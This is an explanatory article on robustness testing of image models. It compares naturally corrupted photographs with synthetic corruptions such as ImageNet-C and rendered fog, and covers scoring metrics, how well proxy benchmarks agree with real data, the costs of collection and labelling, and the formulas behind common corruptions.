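# Naturally corrupted test images and their synthetic substitutes: costs, construction and validity in robustness evaluation

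## What natural and synthetic corruptions are, and how robustness is scored

Vision models learn to recognise things from large collections of photographs, many of them taken in daylight and clear weather. Robustness evaluation measures how well a model keeps working when pictures are degraded, for example by fog, blur, darkness, noise or snow. The test requires degraded pictures and the correct answer for each. An evaluator can photograph a street in fog and have a person label what it contains, or take an already labelled photograph of a street on a clear day and add the fog with software.

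*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) uses both natural and synthetic fog. Its Foggy Driving set holds 101 photographs of real fog, 51 taken with a phone camera around Zurich and 50 from the web. The team labelled the regions of each picture by hand, using 19 classes such as road, car and person. Its Foggy Cityscapes set adds synthetic fog to Cityscapes, an existing collection of labelled street scenes. The software estimates how far away each point of a scene lies and fades distant points towards the colour of the haze. Cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the original labels still fit. The team rendered the scenes at five fog densities, with visibility ranging from about 600 metres down to about 50.

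Fog added to clear photographs of sunny scenes with sharp shadows did not look real. For the high-quality part of the set, the team therefore kept only overcast scenes in which the software had taken its haze colour from the sky, which left 550 of 3,475 finely labelled images.

### The two kinds of corruption and the case for the cheaper one

A naturally corrupted image is an unaltered photograph whose degradation arose when the camera took it, for example from fog, motion, darkness or a dirty lens. A synthetic corruption is a degradation that an algorithm, a simulator or an image generator adds to an existing image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard synthetic benchmark. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the validation images of ImageNet, a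 large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. This produces 75 corrupted versions of each image.

Both kinds of image produce a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. Whether a test set is shifted therefore depends on the model's training data as well as on the test images. *LAION-C* (2025) raises the possibility that models trained on huge web datasets do well on older shifted test sets because those sets are closer to their training data, rather than because the models are more robust.

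The argument for synthetic test sets is mostly that they cost less than natural ones. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argue that a natural set requires gathering samples from a distribution that existing datasets do not cover and then labeling them. A synthetic set requires neither step, because the evaluator corrupts images that already have labels.

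Labelling real corrupted images can take a long time. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) is a later and bigger collection of driving scenes with 1,000 real foggy images, and its annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours on each picture. They had to outline everything in a street scene, which takes far longer than naming the one object in a photograph. The fog added to the work, because annotators first labelled what they could make out, then consulted a clear-weather photograph of the same place and the original video to settle the rest. Synthetic fog avoids this difficulty because the label comes from the clear original. However, a model can then be marked wrong for missing an object that no human could find in the corrupted picture.

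When an evaluator uses a synthetic test set in place of a natural one, it becomes a proxy benchmark, a test set that stands in for the one that would measure the quantity of interest directly. This assumes that a model's score on the proxy carries information about its score on naturally corrupted images. The lower cost of the synthetic set does not support that assumption. Laugros and colleagues describe the evidence as divided, because synthetic blur is a good guide to real blur but other synthetic corruptions are poor guides to any natural corruption.

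### What "natural corruption" refers to

Researchers use "natural corruption" to mean at least three different things, so readers have to check how each paper uses the phrase.

In the narrow sense used above, natural corruptions are real photographs of degraded quality. Laugros and colleagues use the term much more broadly, for distribution shifts that arise naturally in real applications. Their examples include ImageNet-Sketch (hand-drawn sketches), ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions), and ObjectNet (objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds). They also include ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a common classifier gets wrong, and ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. None of the five was built around fog, blur or darkness, and an image can fit this broader definition without any loss of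 quality, as a crisp pencil drawing of a dog does.

A third usage instead applies the term "natural corruption" to algorithmic transforms of the ImageNet-C kind, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie do in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) still describes the Hendrycks and Dietterich benchmark as containing "19 real-world corruptions", although software produces them all.

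*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the dataset relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Natural shifts therefore include sketches, new viewpoints and foggy photographs, so "naturally corrupted" can be reserved for degraded photographs. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between algorithmic stress tests and studies of degradation in real cameras.

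The distinction affects how useful a result is. If "natural corruption robustness" is measured on sketches and odd viewpoints, an engineer with a camera on a foggy road learns little from its correlation with a synthetic benchmark, whether it is good or poor. Rendered fog could still be a good substitute for real fog even if the correlation with sketches is poor.

Collections of real corrupted images mix changes in quality with changes in content, as Mintun and colleagues point out. Photographs from foggy days may show different roads and traffic from the clear-weather set, and either the fog or the change of scene can lower a model's accuracy. ACDC reduces this problem by pairing images from two drives along each route, one in bad conditions and one in good, matched by GPS position.

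### Scoring one model

Accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Detection and segmentation have their own measures, but an evaluator can subtract and compare those in the same way. A robustness test yields two accuracies per model, which Taori and colleagues call acc₁ (accuracy on ordinary test images) and acc₂ (accuracy on shifted ones).

The simplest way to combine the two is the accuracy drop, acc₁ − acc₂. Laugros and colleagues use it because industry generally does. They call it "residual robustness", which can mislead because a higher value means a less robust model. They also warn that the drop compares models fairly only when their ordinary accuracy is similar. In an extreme example, a model that guesses at random among ten classes scores about 10% on both clear and foggy images, so its drop is about zero.

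Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is one point more accurate on shifted images, but it loses 14 points from its ordinary accuracy while A loses 5. They would call A the more robust, and to avoid the confusion they ask whether a model does better on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

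Answering it requires a baseline. Call it β(x), the shifted accuracy that one expects from a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Taori and colleagues constructed β from 78 standard models, meaning models trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any special measure for robustness. They transformed both accuracies of each model with the logit function, which *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives as ln(x) − ln(1 − x), and fitted a straight line to the results. For a new model, one reads the line at the model's ordinary accuracy, converts the prediction back into a percentage and subtracts it from the accuracy the model actually achieved. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% is a step almost four times as long as going from 50% to 55%. This fits the intuition that the last few errors are the hardest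 to remove, but Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the straightest lines.

In the example, suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% typically reach 81%. (These two baseline figures are invented for the illustration.)

| Score | Model A (80% → 75%) | Model B (90% → 76%) | Better-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
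| Accuracy on shifted images | 75% | 76% | B |
| Accuracy drop | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| Shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy | 0.94 | 0.84 | A |
| Effective robustness | +7 points | −5 points | A |

The result in the last row hardly depends on the invented figures. A comes out ahead whenever standard models gain more than one point of shifted accuracy as their ordinary accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, as they should on almost any test set.

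B is still the better of the two models to deploy, because it gets more images right in fog and many more right in sunshine. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method does anything beyond making models generally better.

A change to a model can also raise effective robustness, ρ, while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the modified model and f is the original. They say a useful method should have positive values on both scores. If B were a modified version of A, its relative robustness would be +1 point, but its effective robustness would still be negative.

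The weak part of this measure is its baseline, which depends on which models one counts as standard and may not be a single line. For ImageNet-A, which contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified, the plot of accuracies bends sharply at that network's own accuracy, and Taori and colleagues had to fit it in two pieces. The definition also assumes the same ordinary test set for every model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) examines models trained on different photo collections, for which ImageNet is not obviously the ordinary set.

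The meaning of "effective robustness" has started to vary. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses the term for the ratio in the third row of the table and acknowledges the conflict with its earlier meaning. The choice of definition mattered a good deal in that paper. Across fifteen training runs of small image models, the ratio had a correlation of +0.978 with training length. When Ponnock recomputed the score as a distance from a fitted line, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on the baseline models. The exact values deserve little weight because the recalculation used at most 24 models within a narrow band of ordinary accuracy, too few to fit a line reliably. However, the correlation was negative under every workable baseline that Ponnock tried.

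### Comparing two test sets

To test a proxy, researchers score the same models on both the synthetic and the natural set and check how well the scores agree. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect rising line). It ignores constant offsets, so if every model scores exactly 20 points lower on the synthetic set than on the natural one, r is still 1. The mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the two scores, would be 20 points.

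Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not their scores. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A ranking reversal occurs when one model performs better than another on the proxy but worse on natural images. If the top two of four models are reversed and the others keep their places, the correlation is still 0.8, even though the best model on the proxy is not the best on natural images.

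The two coefficients can differ widely. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ran 24 face recognition models on 12 synthetic and 7 real datasets. For one synthetic set, SynMulti-PIE, error rates had an average Pearson correlation of 0.85 with those on the real sets, but an average rank correlation of −0.10. A few very weak models can cause this if their error rates are far above the rest on both kinds of data. They can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the order among the good models, which is usually what people want to know, is close to random.

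Evaluators use proxies for three different jobs, and the relevant measure depends on the job. One is estimating a score, such as how often a camera system will fail in fog, which requires a small absolute error. Correlation is not enough for this unless the evaluator also has a natural sample to correct the offset.

Someone choosing between candidate models only needs a benchmark to rank them correctly. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a synthetic drone benchmark as trustworthy if it leads to the same choice of model as real images do, even if the scores differ. In the paper's road-debris test, all four systems scored lower on synthetic images than on real ones, but their ranking stayed the same. In a second test, with other detectors, the preferred model changed between real and synthetic images.

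The remaining job is to find the conditions under which a model breaks. Synthetic corruption has an advantage here, because an evaluator can render the same street in fog with 150 metres of visibility and then with 50, which can't be arranged with real weather. An overall average is of little use for this purpose. *CNS-Bench* (2025) examined seven levels of contrast loss and found that the ranking of models can change from one level to the next, which a single averaged score conceals. Correlation across models also matters less, because a failure that appears only in thick rendered fog still gives the evaluator something specific to look for in real photographs, and a handful of those may be enough to confirm it.

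## Estimating what a naturally corrupted test set costs

To build a test set from real photographs, an evaluator has to specify the condition, find it or wait for it, screen candidate images, balance the classes, label the images, review the labels, and resolve privacy and licensing issues. Labelling is often the largest cost, but for a rare condition the search can cost more. Nearly all of these costs scale with the number of images, so that number is worth estimating first.

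### How many images the test needs

Suppose a model correctly labels about 70% of foggy photographs, and the evaluator wants to know that figure to within 2 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of images:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the accuracy and d is the margin, both written as fractions. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.02, the test set needs 2,017 images. Because the margin is squared, a margin of 1 point requires four times as many images, while a margin of 5 points requires only 323. For ImageNet-V2, introduced in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) chose 10,000 images, which gives a margin of at most 1 point.

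A natural counterpart to ImageNet-C, with fifteen corruptions at five severities, would have 75 conditions. At 2,017 images per condition, it would need about 151,000 photographs. If 1% of candidate photographs are usable, someone would have to screen about 15 million.

A screener needs fewer photographs if they check each one for all fifteen corruptions at once. If every corruption appears in 1% of the source and its five severities are equally common, each of the 75 conditions appears once in 500 photographs, so about a million photographs would supply 2,017 images of each. But severities are not equally common, and the rarest condition determines how many photographs the screener needs. A condition that appears once in 10,000 photographs requires about 20 million. Few evaluators need all 75 conditions. Someone testing a road camera might want fog, rain and night, a test set of about 6,000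 images at 2,017 per condition.

Choosing between two models is a different sum, because both models can label the same images. What matters then is D, the share of images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If δ is the difference in accuracy, the number of images is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For two models that disagree on 10% of images and differ in accuracy by 2 percentage points, n is about 1,950. In a sample of that size, only the better model would be right on about 117 images, and only the worse model on about 78. If the models had accuracies of 70% and 72% and were tested on separate samples, each would need about 8,000 images. D is unknown at the start, but a pilot of a few hundred images gives an estimate, which is useful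 because doubling D to 20% doubles n.

Both formulas assume independent images, but consecutive video frames are not independent. Sakaridis and colleagues kept the images they selected from each ACDC recording at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. Even at that spacing, images from one foggy morning share the same fog, light and part of town, so extra images from the same drive are cheap but add little information. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per drive and r measures how alike they are. With 20 images per drive and an r of 0.1 (an invented value), the requirement rises from 2,017 images to about 5,800, from more than 290 drives.

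### What four collections took

Four image collections have detailed records of the work that went into them. VizWiz-Classification is the closest to a general set of naturally corrupted images. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari assembled it from phone pictures that blind people had taken to learn what was in front of them (*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*). ACDC contains the Swiss driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet were not designed to include degraded pictures, but building a blur or fog set would take most of the same work.

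| Collection | Starting material | Images kept | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz-Classification | 39,189 photographs | 8,900 | Three workers per image |
| ImageNet-V2 | 208,145 photographs | 10,000 | At least ten workers per image, then 33 rounds of review |
| ObjectNet | 95,824 commissioned photographs | 50,000 | 5,982 workers, about 1.5 minutes per object |
| ACDC | Several days of video | 4,006 | 3.3 hours of labelling per image |

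To build ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers an average of $10 an hour, which comes to 25 cents a photograph and about $24,000 in total. They discarded about 48% of the photographs, so each one they kept cost about 48 cents. These figures exclude the cost of checking the photographs and the researchers' own time. According to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*, the team spent three years conceiving the dataset and designing the app that gave workers their instructions, and another year collecting the photographs.

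Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid a higher price, $1.08 per image, for the 61,940 photographs of everyday objects they commissioned around the world for *GeoDE*. This covered the photographers and a quality-checking team but again no researcher time. At that price, 2,017 photographs would cost about $2,200, and the 151,000 for a full grid about $163,000. These estimates apply only to corruptions that a photographer can produce on request, such as blur or low light, and not to fog.

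### Specifying the condition and waiting for it

Specifying which images count as corrupted costs little, but a vague rule causes trouble at every later stage. Two people must be able to look at the same picture and agree whether it counts. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) told annotators to call fog light when visibility fell below 1 kilometre and dense when it fell below 100 metres. For the blind photographers' pictures, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari counted a flaw such as blur if at least two of five workers reported it.

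Severity is harder to specify because, as *FogDrive* (2026) puts it, "weather cannot be commanded". A collector can only record how thick the fog was. Anyone who wants the same number of images at each of five severity levels will gather far more images of light fog than they need while waiting for thick fog.

The wait for a particular weather condition can be very long. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog is present during 0.01% of typical driving in North America, or one hour in every 10,000. Even in foggy regions, fog with visibility below 50 metres occurs at most about 15 times a year.

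Bijelic and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland on two two-week trips, in February and December. Their cameras recorded 1.4 million frames, and annotators labelled every hundredth one. This gave about 1,000 labelled frames of dense fog, 1,000 of light fog, 4,000 of snow or rain and 5,500 of clear weather. Even on trips planned for bad weather, they got only about one labelled frame of dense fog for every 10 kilometres driven. They also found that extreme conditions were local and changed very quickly, which makes them hard to chase by car.

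The ACDC team needed only several days of video because it recorded each condition while it was present and then kept only the parts where it was intense. Those days don't include time spent waiting for the conditions to occur. A team that lives near regular fog can go out on the right morning, but a team that has to travel also pays for the mornings without fog.

Bad weather also affects the equipment. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports that when the camera for the Foggy Zurich driving set was mounted outside the car, dew soon formed on the lens and blurred the pictures, so the camera was moved behind the windscreen. The ACDC team also put the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but left it outside at night and for the clear-weather drives. The windscreen is therefore a second difference, besides the fog, between ACDC's foggy images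 and their clear counterparts.

Those clear counterparts require a second drive along every route, which several teams have judged worthwhile. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) describes a fog dataset with matching drives in overcast weather, and *MUSES* (2024) supplies a normal-condition image for each of its 2,500 driving samples.

Collectors can use a fog chamber instead of waiting for natural fog. Bijelic and colleagues recorded 35,000 frames in one, with visibility set at 30, 40 or 50 metres, and labelled 1,500 of them. Collectors can control the severity of the fog in a chamber, but they can record only a narrow range of scenes.

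### Screening candidates and balancing the classes

The amount of screening needed depends mainly on the source. People rarely keep or share their bad photographs, and *OOWL500* (2021) notes that pictures of objects in poor light, out of focus or blurred by motion are hard to collect in quantity. General driving collections also contain few bad-weather or night images. Among 10,000 finely labelled pictures in BDD100K, a large set of road scenes, Sakaridis and colleagues found 765 with snow, 345 taken at night, 213 with rain and 23 (0.23%) with fog.

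Blind photographers cannot check their shots on the screen, so their pictures are a much richer source of natural corruptions. Of the 7,147 images in VizWiz-Classification that have quality labels, 2,528 (35%) are blurred, 320 are too bright, 287 are too dark and 169 have an obstructed view. The most common flaw is poor framing, found in 3,755 images, but it results from where the camera pointed and does not reduce image quality.

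The effect on the search is large:

| Margin at 70% accuracy | Corrupted images needed | To screen, if 35% qualify (blur, blind photographers) | To screen, if 1% qualify | To screen, if 0.23% qualify (fog, BDD100K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 230 | 8,100 | 35,000 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 910 | 32,300 | 140,000 |
| ±2 points | 2,017 | 5,700 | 202,000 | 877,000 |
| ±1 point | 8,068 | 22,800 | 807,000 | 3.5 million |

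At one second per image, a person needs about 244 hours for 877,000 images. The 15 million images for a full grid take 4,200 hours, or roughly two working years.

A usable image must also show an object from one of the test's classes. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari could check this cheaply because five people had already written captions for every picture. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept an image if a name appeared in at least two of the five, which reduced 39,189 images to 15,567. Recht and colleagues had no captions, so they searched Flickr by keyword and paid crowdworkers to look through grids of 48 pictures. Each grid included at least six images from the original ImageNet as a check on the workers. Ten or more workers judged each of the 208,145 candidates, which comes to over two million judgements.

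Balancing the classes makes the search longer because each image must show both the corruption and the right class. If 1% of images are foggy and 1% show a bicycle, about one in 10,000 shows a bicycle in fog, and perhaps fewer if people cycle less in fog. Recht and colleagues ran short of images in some classes even though they weren't looking for corruptions, so they had to extend the date range, download more pictures per class and translate their search terms into other languages.

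Commissioned photographs are easier to balance across classes than existing ones. Barbu and colleagues offered each worker a choice of ten objects and showed rare objects more often than common ones, which spread the images fairly evenly over 313 classes. Collectors who depend on existing pictures usually can't control how many they get of each class. The classes in VizWiz-Classification range from 4 images to 1,311, so its overall accuracy depends mostly on common objects.

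The same applies to the corruptions. For a model with 40% accuracy, near the middle of the range that Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari report, the margin is about 2 points on the blurred images, nearly 6 on the dark images and more than 7 on the obscured ones. An evaluator could use this collection to rank models on blur, but for darkness it would separate only models whose accuracies are far apart.

### Labelling degraded images

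How much work a label takes depends first on the task. ACDC's 3.3 hours per image come to about 13,200 hours for the whole collection, more than six years of full-time work for one person, and its thousand foggy images account for a quarter of that. For VizWiz-Classification, workers only ticked the objects they saw in a list of ten suggestions and said whether there were any others, but they still had to complete roughly 46,000 forms.

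Degradation adds to the cost because it removes details that distinguish similar objects. An annotator who can't see whether a distant shape is a van or a bus has to guess from the context, and another may guess differently. The usual remedy is to hire more people to label each image and take a majority vote. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari also screened their workers. Of 100 people who took a qualification test of difficult examples, 38 passed, and 31 remained after a trial on 1,000 images. They also excluded ambiguous classes and breeds of dog and cat that most people cannot tell apart.

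In the supplement, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari list the signs that made them recheck a worker, including an unusual completion time and at least 4 answers out of 12 that differed from those of both other workers. The second sign is useful for clear photographs but less informative for blurred ones, where a careful worker may disagree with the others because nobody can see the object properly. Dismissing every worker who disagrees will make the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

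More information about the scene helps more than extra votes. The ACDC team recorded which parts of each picture its annotators could label only with the help of the clear photograph and the video. These parts made up more than 5% of the pixels in most classes. BDD100K's annotators labelled bad-weather images the same way as any others, and Sakaridis and colleagues say the resulting labels contain severe errors.

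Without such help, a team may have to leave parts of an image unlabelled. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, a 2018 paper on Foggy Zurich, reports that the researchers collected 3,808 foggy frames but chose only 16 with dense fog for detailed labelling. They marked a region as void if the fog made its class uncertain.

Commissioned photographs largely avoid the problem. The worker knows which object is in front of the camera, so even an unrecognisable picture has a label. Barbu and colleagues found that workers either followed the instructions almost perfectly or got nearly every picture wrong, which gave the team more confidence in the labels of images that were hard to recognise. Commissioning photographs may be the cheapest way to get reliable labels for very blurred or dark pictures.

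### Reviewing the labels without losing the hard images

Researchers often review images themselves, and published prices leave out that time. Recht and colleagues inspected every image in ImageNet-V2, replaced the ones they rejected and repeated the process until nothing changed. This took 33 rounds, though most altered only a few images. Barbu and colleagues had every ObjectNet picture checked by hand. The images they removed included photographs of screens, which made up 23% of all submissions because many workers did not own the object they had chosen.

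Review can remove the very images that a corrupted test set is meant to contain. Recht and colleagues rejected pictures that were "unclear, blurry, severely occluded", along with drawings and wrong objects. Their review raised a ResNet model's accuracy by about 4 points, though removing blur can account for only part of that gain. The rule suited their aim of matching the original ImageNet, but in a blur benchmark it would make the test easier than real conditions.

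In a hypothetical test set, annotators cannot read 200 of 1,000 foggy photographs. A model labels 75% of the readable photographs correctly and 20% of the unreadable ones, so its true accuracy is 64%. If the evaluator discards the unreadable photographs, the measured accuracy is 75%. This 11-point error is much larger than the 2-point margin from the sample-size formula, and collecting more images will not reduce it.

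Selection on this scale is plausible. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet, and Recht and colleagues nearly eliminated that gap by keeping only the easiest candidate images in their pool.

Much of the selection happens before anyone reviews a label. The GeoDE instructions asked for good light and no motion blur, and the ObjectNet app made workers confirm that each picture was not too blurry. The caption filter for VizWiz-Classification had a similar effect, since it excluded pictures in which hardly anyone could name an object. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) leaves objects smaller than 20 by 20 pixels out of its test, and distant vehicles are often the first things to disappear in fog.

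There is a reasonable case for discarding an image when nobody can establish what it shows, because a model's answer to it cannot be right or wrong in any useful sense. But an image that is unreadable on its own may still have a known answer, from a clear photograph of the same place or from the person who took it. The evaluator should keep those images in the test and report how many others were discarded. ACDC offers a second score, which rewards models for low confidence in regions that people could not read from the bad-weather image alone. MUSES similarly provides maps of how difficult each object was to label.

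Privacy and licensing cost less per image, but someone has to look at every picture. Barbu and colleagues found faces in 0.2% of ObjectNet submissions and other private information in 0.03%. In GeoDE, 0.78% of images contained identifiable information, even though the instructions warned against photographing people and licence plates. Blurring a face protects privacy but adds a synthetic corruption to an image that is supposed to be unaltered.

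Ownership is simplest when the collector pays for the pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold the copyright to all their pictures and have the photographers' permission to use them in machine learning. Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet on the condition that nobody trains a model on it, and put a one-pixel red border around each picture so others can spot copies in training data. A test set loses much of its value once models have trained on it, so these measures protect the money already spent.

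### What the synthetic set costs

A synthetic set is cheap to build only if suitable labelled images already exist, as they do for ImageNet classes. A factory that wants to test a camera on its own products may have to take and label a few thousand clear images before it can corrupt any.

The cost of running the models is often the larger surprise. ImageNet-C makes 75 corrupted copies of 50,000 images, so each model must process 3.75 million images. At ten images a second, this takes a little over four days. That is a nuisance for a small model on the evaluator's own hardware, but per-call charges for a commercial model can be the main expense. At an assumed price of one cent per image, the full benchmark costs $37,500 per model, or $750,000 for twenty models. A natural set of 2,017 photographs costs about $20 per model.

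At those prices, running one model on the full synthetic benchmark costs about 17 times as much as commissioning 2,017 photographs at GeoDE's rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the synthetic run covers 75 conditions and the photographs might cover one. Still, it shows that a test set that is cheaper to build can be more expensive to use, especially if the evaluator tests new models every month.

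Evaluators can spend less by using fewer images. With 2,017 originals in all 75 versions, testing each model takes about 151,000 calls, which cost around $1,500 at a cent each. The margin of error for each condition is still about 2 points at 70% accuracy. All 75 results come from the same originals, so they are not independent. If those originals happen to be easy, every score will be too high, and averaging over the conditions will not correct the error.

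### What AI tools had made cheaper by 2026

Screening has benefited most from automation. In 2018, software was already used to rank Foggy Zurich's 3,808 frames by fog density before 16 were picked for labelling. Models can now find images that match a written description, so an evaluator no longer has to pay someone to look through 877,000 frames for fog. Software also helps find near-duplicates. Recht and colleagues compared images by several measures, then checked the closest pairs by eye.

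However, automatic screening can bring back the selection problem. Recht and colleagues avoided Flickr's "relevance" ordering because a model trained on ImageNet might have produced it, which would have favoured pictures that such models recognise. A modern screener that searches for "a bicycle in fog" may likewise miss the bicycles that are hardest to see. It is safer to have software search only for fog and have people identify the bicycles. The evaluator should also check a random sample of rejected images, since the software may overlook very light fog or mistake very thick fog for an empty picture.

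How much labelling work can be saved depends on what the labels are for. Gohari and colleagues started with 1.2 million frames from drives in bad weather and poor light, and thinned them to about 156,000. To train a small, fast detector without human labelling, they labelled frames with SAM3, a larger model that finds objects from text prompts. On a separate test set, the detector's mean average precision, which measures how well it finds objects and draws boxes around them, rose from 34% to 50%.

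Gohari and colleagues drew 3,169 boxes by hand on the 750 images in their test set. SAM3 was too inaccurate to replace them. Measured against the hand-drawn labels, it averaged 56%, with 69% in fog on a university campus but only 27% on unlit highways. If SAM3 had labelled the test set, its labels would have been worst in the conditions that most needed testing, and a model that found a car SAM3 had missed would have been penalised for a correct detection. People can still save time by correcting labels drafted by AI, or by labelling a sample by hand and using it to correct the AI's results statistically.

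The physical work has hardly changed. A crew still has to be on the road when fog arrives, keep water off the lens, and return on a clear day if it wants matching images. Paid photographers still have to take their pictures and agree to their use. A modest budget can cover a natural set of a few thousand blurred or dark images, because people can produce those conditions themselves. Better software does not shorten the wait for thick fog, and that wait may cost more than everything else.

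## Corrupting labelled images by algorithm

ImageNet-C, the benchmark from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, follows a fixed procedure that many later benchmarks adapt:

1. Take the 50,000 labelled validation images of ImageNet.
2. Apply 15 corruptions from four families: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression).
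3. Repeat each corruption at five severities and save the results as lightly compressed JPEG files.
4. Take a model that has not trained on these corruptions, run it on the clean images and all 75 corrupted versions, and record the share it gets wrong in each.
5. Divide the errors by those of a reference model and average over the 15 corruptions.

Under the training rule in step 4, Hendrycks and Dietterich let researchers use any other training data, ordinary adjustments such as cropping and mirroring, and even distortions outside the test, such as uniform noise. They discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one type of blur does not necessarily handle another, so training on the test corruptions would make a model look more robust than it is. The benchmark includes four extra corruptions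 for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation. The rule is hard to enforce for models trained on web images, many of which are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

### What the software does to a picture

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, which here run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). In the formulas below, x is the original picture and y is the corrupted one.

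Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every value:

y = clip(x + σz)

The software draws a new z for each colour of each pixel from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ controls the strength of the noise, and "clip" sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With σ = 0.1, about two-thirds of mid-grey pixels (0.5) end up between 0.4 and 0.6. Photographs taken in poor light have similar noise but are also dark, whereas this corruption leaves the overall brightness roughly unchanged.

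Defocus blur is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

y(i, j) = Σ k(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v)

The weights k add up to 1. An out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light into a disc, so the weights are equal inside a disc and zero outside it. A disc with a radius of 3 pixels covers 29 pixels, so each contributes about 3% of the new value. Details smaller than the disc disappear. The algorithm applies the same disc across the whole picture, whereas a real lens blurs objects by different amounts depending on their distance.

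For JPEG compression, the software saves the picture as a low-quality JPEG and opens it again. Saving splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At low quality, most of the fine patterns round to zero, which smears edges and makes the blocks visible. Phones and websites compress pictures in the same way, so this synthetic corruption is practically identical to the real one, unlike the synthetic weather effects.

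Fog is an overlay:

y = (x + a·m) × M / (M + a)

Here m is a random cloud pattern generated separately for each picture, a is the thickness of the fog, and M is the highest value in the original picture. The diamond-square algorithm generates the cloud by starting with the corners of a grid and repeatedly filling in the midpoints with the average of their neighbours plus a random amount. The multiplication brings the values back into range and also reduces contrast. With a = 1.5 and M = 1, the difference between a light object and a dark one shrinks to 40% of the original. Frost is a weighted sum of the picture and a photograph of ice crystals. Neither effect varies with distance, unlike the fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

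### From 76 error rates to one score

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A model's corruption error (CE) for one corruption is its average error over the five severities divided by AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

Suppose a model gets 40% of foggy images wrong and AlexNet gets 70% wrong. The model's corruption error for fog is 40/70, or 57%. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images. If those errors are 24% and 43.5%, the result is

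(40 − 24) / (70 − 43.5) = 16 / 26.5 ≈ 60%

The 16 points in the numerator are the model's accuracy drop, so the relative corruption error compares two accuracy drops. The clean errors in this example are close to those of ResNet-50 and AlexNet, but the benchmark's fog is harsher than in the example. AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of the benchmark's fog images and ResNet-50 about 54%, which gives a corruption error of 66% and a relative corruption error of 79%.

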